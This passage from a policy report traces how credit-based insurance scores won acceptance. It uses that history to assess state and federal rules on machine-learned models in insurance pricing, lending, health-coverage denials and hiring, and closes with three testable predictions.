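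Colorado's law on algorithms defines external data to include credit scores, shopping patterns and telematics, which are recordings of how someone drives. The state had adopted NCOIL's model law in the 2000s and let insurers use credit with conditions. The law on algorithms adds a duty to consider how the scores affect different racial groups, which NCOIL's members had discussed and avoided.

### New York's circular

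New York's Department of Financial Services proposed a circular letter on the subject in January 2024 and issued the final version, Circular Letter No. 7, that July. It covers underwriting and pricing by all insurers licensed in the state, so it is broader than Colorado's first rule. It has no numerical threshold. Insurers should ask three questions about any AI system or external data:

1. Does it have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, or on people who are otherwise similar?
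2. If so, is there a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation?
3. If there is, could another variable or method serve the same business purpose with a smaller effect?

New York does not expect insurers to collect data on race for this purpose, but they may infer race with accepted statistical methods. The department suggests several measures, including the ratio of one group's approval rate to another's, and leaves the choice to the insurer.

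The third question repeats one Congress asked the FTC about credit scores. The FTC made a few attempts and found no such alternative. New York expects each insurer to do its own search, using whatever data it has. Machine-learned models could make that search more likely to succeed, because modelers can often build many versions that predict about equally well and then compare their effects on different groups. But an insurer that makes little effort may find nothing, and the circular gives the department no simple way to tell how hard an insurer looked.

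The circular also requires an insurer that turns someone down or charges more to give specific reasons. The insurer cannot excuse vague reasons by saying that a vendor keeps its algorithm secret. Under the NCOIL law, a standard phrase from the score's vendor was enough.

A circular states how the department reads existing law, so an insurer could argue in court that the department has gone beyond the statutes. The Washington commissioner's rules on credit had the same weakness. Insurers may prefer to comply, because the department also examines them on everything else.

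### What regulators kept from credit scoring

The newer rules reuse several of the conditions that lawmakers placed on credit-based insurance scores.

| Safeguard | For credit scores | For machine-learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator can examine the model | Yes, usually in confidence | Kept, with checklists and a questionnaire |
| Reasons for customers | Up to four, often standard phrases | Stricter in New York |
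| Forbidden inputs | Race, income, address and others | Kept; Colorado also covers results |
| No reliance on the model alone | Insurer must consider another factor | Often a promise of human review |
| Exception for misfortune | In at least 19 states | Not in the NAIC bulletin |
| Testing results by race | Occasional government studies | New, in Colorado and New York |
| Written program and list of models | No | New |
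| Checks after a model is in use | Updates to the credit data | New checks on the model itself |
| Supervision of vendors | Filing of the vendor's model | New NAIC framework in draft |

A requirement for human review may prove as easy to satisfy as the old rule against deciding solely on credit. Insurers could satisfy that rule by adding a second factor, and an employee who approves every recommendation would satisfy the review requirement. Imsirovic's request for an example of a changed decision is therefore a good one.

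Testing by race is the largest addition. Missouri, Texas and the FTC each studied racial differences in credit scores once, long after insurers had adopted the scores. Colorado makes insurers responsible for testing for such differences and for repeating the tests as their models change.

The loss of the misfortune exception is less noticeable but could matter. A customer with a poor credit score can point to a divorce or a layoff, but has less to point to when a model uses hundreds of inputs. At an NAIC meeting in late 2025, a consumer representative asked for a right to review and correct the data that insurers use (NAIC, 2025). People already have that right with credit reports.

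Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025) describes the draft vendor framework as a risk-based proposal for companies that sell data and models. It addresses a long-standing practice, since most insurers had also bought their credit scores from outside companies.

### What insurers object to

Insurers accept the bulletin more readily than further measures. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association praised it in March 2026 for relying on established regulatory standards. A few months earlier, he had said the industry agreed that there was no need for a model law on AI, and had asked whether the trial of the questionnaire would be mandatory. Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, answered that the NAIC had no power to compel states to take part. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported the industry's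 resistance to the trial.

Insurers lobbied hard for a model law on credit scoring in 2002 because they were trying to prevent bans. There is no comparable threat to their machine-learned models, so a new statute would mostly give insurers more duties.

Their legal objection is to testing by race. Shapo argues that under the rating laws, prices must match expected costs, and legislatures can then make specific exceptions, such as bans on using race. He opposes adding a general rule against neutral factors that fall more heavily on one group, saying it would create uncertainty about every factor an insurer uses. The NAIC itself once told the Supreme Court that a disparate impact approach "overthrows state laws" on underwriting.

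That objection is weaker against Colorado than against New York. Colorado's legislature made the exception itself, as Shapo says legislatures should, and kept the link to costs. He would prefer legislatures to make exceptions one factor at a time, but insurers now use so many factors that this would be very slow.

### How far a federal override would reach

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration urged Congress to temporarily stop states from enforcing certain AI laws, and Congress declined. In December the president issued Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and had agencies consider whether they could use federal funding to discourage such laws. On March 20, 2026, the White House released a framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". An NAIC staff member, Shana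 Oppenheim, told regulators that the framework was not binding.

Most federal attempts to override state AI laws would probably not reach the insurance rules, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields state insurance laws from federal laws that are not specifically about insurance. A general override would therefore leave Colorado's statute in force, since it is part of the state's insurance law. Congress could still override the statute by naming insurance in the text, but an executive order could not.

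The details of the proposals support the same conclusion. The White House framework would let states keep enforcing general consumer protection laws and would rely on existing industry regulators. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would bar states from regulating the development of AI models, including by requiring tests before release. *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026) reported that the draft would let states regulate how people use AI. A rule on insurance pricing regulates use. Trahan's later bill, the revised FRONTIER Act, would not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026).

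The state rules for vendors are more vulnerable to federal preemption. The White House framework would stop states from regulating model development or holding developers liable for others' unlawful use of their models. A company that sells a pricing model to insurers could argue that it is a developer and is not in the business of insurance. Whether that argument works would depend on the wording of the statute.

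Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, found states passing more rules six months after the president's warning, despite the threat of an override. In November 2026 California's insurance department asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). In December Connecticut, the third state to adopt the NAIC's bulletin, proposed going beyond it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported that insurers there would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by their AI systems.

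## What the history predicts for AI in lending, health coverage and hiring

Insurance regulators can at least check a pricing model against claims. Lenders, health insurers and employers also use models to make decisions about people, but they work under different laws and have different records to check the models against. The history of credit-based insurance scores is a rough guide to which of these uses will become routine.

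### What carried the scores

Six conditions seem to have carried insurance scores to acceptance:

1. Insurers had plentiful outcome data, in the form of claims, that arrived quickly.
2. Competition punished insurers that ignored credit, because their safest customers left for rivals.
3. The law permitted what it did not forbid. A price that matched expected claims was lawful unless a statute made an exception.
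4. Official studies in Texas and at the FTC confirmed that scores predicted claims.
5. Winners were easier to see than losers, because an insurer could present a price increase as a smaller discount.
6. Lawmakers chose safeguards that the industry could live with, such as notices and confidential filings.

The list doesn't include an accepted explanation of why scores worked, because nobody had one. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* found that lawmakers cared about causes. But the states that allowed scores did not require insurers to establish the cause first.

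The evidence is strongest that permissive law mattered, because state laws differed while much else stayed the same. Insurers in California and Hawaii could have bought the same scores and cited the same studies as insurers elsewhere, but both states kept scores out of car insurance. Price optimization also had good data and competition behind it, but failed because the rating laws did not allow it.

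Official studies probably mattered less. They appeared after nearly all large car insurers had started using credit data, so they mainly helped insurers defend an existing practice.

Lending history suggests that evidence of accuracy can matter less than people's belief in it. Herrine, in *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, notes that more than 80 percent of lending decisions used credit scores by 1990, but that software able to predict a borrower's future profits well enough for a lending decision did not go on sale until 1992. He argues that lenders' perception of accuracy was as important as accuracy itself. Scores were also faster and cheaper than human judgment, so lenders had a reason to use them even if they were no better.

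The table applies the six conditions to three current uses of AI. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Condition | Lending | Health coverage | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, quick outcome data | Yes | Weak, because the decision changes the outcome | Weak, because employers see only the people they hire |
| Competition that punishes non-users | Yes | Partly, through costs | Partly, through costs |
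| Law that permits what it does not forbid | More than before July 2026 | No | Partly |
| Official studies confirming prediction | For ordinary scores only | None apparent | None apparent |
| More visible winners than losers | Probably | No | Both are hard to see |
| Safeguards the industry can live with | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Lending

American financial companies have used machine learning to detect fraud for decades, but banks have been slower to let it decide who gets a loan. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) attributes the delay to regulatory and technical problems and describes how large banks are overcoming them. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, developed the framework with banks that build such models themselves, so it is a better guide to how the models work than to how common they are.

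A traditional lending score adds up points, much as an insurance scorecard does. A late payment lowers every borrower's score by roughly the same number of points unless the developer builds separate scorecards for different kinds of borrower, and few developers build more than a dozen. A machine-learned model can treat the same late payment as a weak warning on a card the borrower rarely uses and a strong one on a card they use all the time. It can also learn that people who use a moderate share of their credit limits are safer than people who use almost none or nearly all.

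Most of the conditions hold in lending. Lenders usually find out within a year or two whether a borrower has stopped paying. A lender with a better model can take good borrowers from its rivals, as Progressive did with drivers. Supporters can also point to people who might benefit. In 2020, about one American adult in eight had too little credit history for the most common scores to rate them, and some could now qualify for loans.

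The 2003 law that required the FTC's insurance study also required the Federal Reserve to study lending scores. The Fed reported in 2007 that the scores predicted default. No federal agency seems to have published a similar study of machine-learned underwriting.

The main safeguard for applicants is the adverse action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must state its principal reasons specifically and accurately. Saying that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor affected the decision, and it must list a factor even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. A lender can therefore comply without anyone knowing why the factor predicts default.

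Even with a simple scorecard, the reasons a lender gives for refusing someone depend on which applicants it compares that person with. Suppose a lender requires 100 points and refuses someone who has 80. Federal guidance describes comparing that person either with all applicants or with those who barely passed.

| | This applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who barely passed |
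|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 62 | 42 |
| Debt | 20 | 32 | 34 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 124 | 100 |

Compared with all applicants, this person falls furthest short on payment history, by 22 points. Compared with people who barely passed, this person falls furthest short on debt, by 14 points, and only 2 points short on payment history. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time, but the guidance accepts both. With dozens of factors and room for only four or five reasons, the choice of comparison can decide which reasons the applicant sees.

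Machine-learned models make the reasons for a decision harder to identify because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Some lenders at first built a second, simpler model that imitated the complex one and took the reasons from that. FinRegLab says lenders should not do this, because the imitation can't accurately measure what mattered in the real model. Many lenders now use Shapley values, and others restrict the model so that people can follow it directly. When FinRegLab tested explanation tools with Stanford economists, only some reliably identified the factors that mattered for individual applicants.

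The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, told lenders in a 2022 circular that using a complex algorithm did not excuse missing or vague reasons. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added that lenders using AI could not tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if it wasn't the real reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation, but the Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, still require lenders to give specific reasons.

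The larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Since 1977, the regulation had said that Congress intended this test to apply to lending. Under the test, a neutral-looking practice that fell more heavily on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarizes the new rule, which also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on July 21.

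The new text still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for race or similar traits, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or hurt a group. NCOIL's definition of proxy discrimination in insurance is almost the same. The rule did not change adverse action notices, as the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, acknowledges in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

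The same month, bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what they rescinded, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

If lending follows the insurance pattern, machine-learned underwriting will become routine, and applicants will have notices rather than limits on unequal results. Events so far fit that prediction. But lenders had to answer for disparate impact for almost fifty years, which most insurers never did, and a court could restore that duty. A fair housing group has sued over the rule in Washington, DC. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed a second suit on October 29. The report was written for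 NCLC, whose lawyers are among those representing the plaintiffs in that suit. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

Lenders also lack insurers' protection from federal civil rights law. Patrick Ojo's housing discrimination claim against Farmers failed because of the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which doesn't protect banks. Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. NCLC also names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong credit discrimination laws.

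### Health coverage

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that replace the government's standard Medicare coverage, mostly for people aged 65 and over. In 2020 UnitedHealth, which sells these plans, paid more than $1 billion for naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. This program projects how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital, including how long they will stay in a facility.

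In 2023 the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the program to override doctors and wrongly deny coverage. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the program only guides care planning and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

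Errors in a projection like this can cancel out when an insurer uses it to set a price, but not when the insurer uses it to decide when to stop paying. Suppose a program can't distinguish between 100 patients and projects 20 days of care for each. Half need 10 days and half need 30, so the projection is right on average. An insurer that bases its price on 20 days per patient collects the right total. If it stops paying after 20 days, the patients who need 10 still leave after 10, and the patients who need 30 lose 10 days each. The insurer pays for 1,500 days instead of the 2,000 the patients needed, and the sicker half lose all of the missing days.

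The decision can also distort the data that would reveal the mistake. If payment stops on day 20 and the patient goes home, the record shows a 20-day stay, which makes the projection look accurate. Car insurers' claims data have less of this problem, because charging a driver more doesn't cause a crash. Lending falls in between. Herrine argues that charging risky borrowers higher interest makes them more likely to default, which seems to confirm their scores.

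How closely employees followed the projections is therefore central to the dispute. The health news site STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected number of days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an employee's average, individual stays could have exceeded the projection by more than that, but shorter stays would have had to offset them.

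The law is less permissive in health coverage than in car insurance. A car insurer may charge a price that matches a group's expected cost, but a health plan member is entitled to the covered care that they personally need. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*).

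The positions of winners and losers are the reverse of those in credit scoring. When a health insurer uses an algorithm to shorten patients' stays, any savings reach other members as slightly lower premiums or better benefits, which nobody would trace to the algorithm. The patients who lose coverage know they have lost it, and so do their families and doctors.

Courts have also been less willing to keep the workings of AI systems secret than state legislatures were to keep scoring formulas secret. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in a lawsuit over AI coverage denials, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs will see the documents first, and the public may see only what comes out in filings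 or at trial.

The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2026 the court reset the deadlines for evidence on whether it can proceed as a class action. In August the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a filed-rate defense (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). That defense generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has accepted, so it could block the plaintiffs' claim for the extra amount that members paid for plans whose promises, they say, UnitedHealth did not keep.

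Legislators have meanwhile chosen to require a human to decide, a safeguard that insurers can accept. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars automated systems from making such denials, and an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each one. These laws can't do much for the patients in the UnitedHealth case, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

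The insurance history gives little reason to expect much from the requirement alone, since a clinician who approved every projection would satisfy it. UnitedHealth already says that its tool does not make coverage decisions, so a law to that effect might not require it to change anything. It would help to know how often clinicians depart from the projection, and what happens to those who do so often. The documents in the UnitedHealth case might show this.

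If the pattern holds, rules requiring a clinician will spread with little resistance, but insurers' use of the projections will stay more vulnerable than credit scoring was. In car insurance, the law favored the insurer and the people who lost money were hard to identify, but neither is true in health coverage.

### Hiring

Hiring tools have the weakest outcome data. If an employer uses software to rank 2,000 applicants and hires 40 of the highest-ranked, it will never learn how the other 1,960 would have done. Car insurers also had no claims data on people they refused, but they sold enough policies to people with poor scores, at higher prices, to compare their claims with everyone else's. A claim is also a clear dollar amount, whereas an employer has to judge performance by supervisors' ratings or by how long someone stays.

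Mistakes can therefore go unnoticed. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering every question in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency. An employer using the app would have little chance of discovering such an error from its own records.

Credit checks in hiring show what can happen without outcome data. Employers began checking applicants' credit reports decades ago, and Herrine concludes that the reports do not seem to give them any useful information. The checks spread anyway because they were cheap and people thought borrowing revealed character. Washington restricted them in 2007, and Illinois and Oregon followed in 2010, although all three states let insurers use credit. Insurers, unlike employers, had strong evidence that credit data predicted the outcomes they cared about.

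New York City was the first place to require audits of hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers tools that employers use in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must compare results by race and sex, and the employer must publish a summary. For example, if a tool passes 20 percent of white applicants and 14 percent of Black applicants, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one and reports a ratio of 0.70.

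The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The auditor also doesn't have to test whether the people who passed do the job better. Early official studies of insurance scores, by contrast, showed that the scores predicted claims before anyone had measured racial differences well. Without evidence on both prediction and racial differences, nobody can tell whether a hiring tool's racial gap has a business justification.

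Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the rule covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply or is ignoring it.

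The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public agencies, called its enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, but the comptroller's auditors found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Enforcement may improve, because the city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. State insurance departments also rarely challenged the scoring models in their files, and that did not change.

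In 2024, Colorado passed a stronger law that covered AI generally and was separate from its statute on insurers' algorithms. It would have required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to start.

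Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the reversal to complaints from industry and the federal government, and say the new law focuses on transparency instead of discrimination. Companies will have to make disclosures and keep documentation when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision, and the people affected will have some rights. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" with the first one.

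A lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay even the milder law, which applies from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The state attorney general must also finish rules on the disclosures by that date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

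Colorado's retreat resembles the insurance compromise of 2002, in which legislators settled for disclosure and did not address unequal results. But that compromise rested on evidence that scores predicted claims, and employers have no comparable evidence to show a skeptical court or legislature. Hiring tools may still persist because few people notice them. Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, and they have no equivalent of the insurance agents who had to explain price increases to angry customers. Going unnoticed is less stable than being accepted, and insurance scores were in that position until about 2001.

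### Where the comparison is weak

Insurance scoring is a single American case, chosen because the practice won acceptance. One success can't show which conditions were necessary, since a practice that failed might have met most of them too. For example, Congress barred health insurers from using genetic information in 2008, although genes can predict illness. In 2011 the European Union's highest court ruled that insurers could not set premiums by sex, although men's and women's car claims differed. Legislators and courts can reject an accurate predictor when they care enough about the reason for rejecting it, so the six conditions describe what helped insurance scores more reliably than they predict what will happen to other practices.

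Politics could also explain recent events. The lending rule followed from the president's 2025 order on disparate impact, and federal pressure contributed to Colorado's repeal. Both outcomes match the insurance pattern, but they might have been different under another administration, even with the same data, competitors and safeguards. They are therefore weak evidence that the pattern is general.

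How well the comparison works also depends on the kind of model. An insurance score had one purpose, and its formula could stay the same for years while claims came in. The comparison works best for the machine-learning models banks use in lending, which FinRegLab says also stay fixed until developers deliberately update them. It works much less well for general AI models, which can read a job application, summarize a medical file and draft the refusal letter. Developers replace these models within months, and often there is no agreed right answer to check their work against.

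A study like the FTC's would be a poor fit for AI models that change often. The FTC's study took almost four years, and the policies in it were at least six years old when it came out. If a developer released a new model every six months, a study with the same delay would describe a version about a dozen releases old. A regulator could work faster by running each new model on a fixed set of test cases. That would show whether the model had changed, but not whether it was right, unless the outcomes of those cases were known.

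Banks and their regulators already treat general models differently. Banks don't widely use generative AI, which produces text and other content, in underwriting because they think they can't manage its risks well enough there. The April 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The exclusion is not a ban, and credit scores spread through car insurance in the 1990s, when most states had no specific rules about them either.

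### Three predictions

With those limits in mind, the history supports three predictions that events could prove wrong.

1. Through the end of 2029, no state will ban machine-learned models from consumer lending decisions, and federal law will still require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. A ban in even one state would disprove this, and so would a federal rule that excused lenders from giving reasons when a model is too complex. This is the safest of the three, because lending meets most of the conditions.

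2. More states will require a clinician to make the final decision on denying care, but denial rates in those states will fall no faster than in others. Researchers could test this by comparing state-regulated plans before and after each law. A clear drop would mean that human review does more in health coverage than the rule against relying solely on credit did in insurance.

3. By the end of 2029, at least one state will prohibit employers from using some kind of automated scoring of job applicants, as several did with credit checks. This is the least certain, because rejected applicants are poorly placed to organize. If no state does it, and nobody has shown that the tools predict job performance, then outcome data matter less to acceptance than the insurance history suggests.
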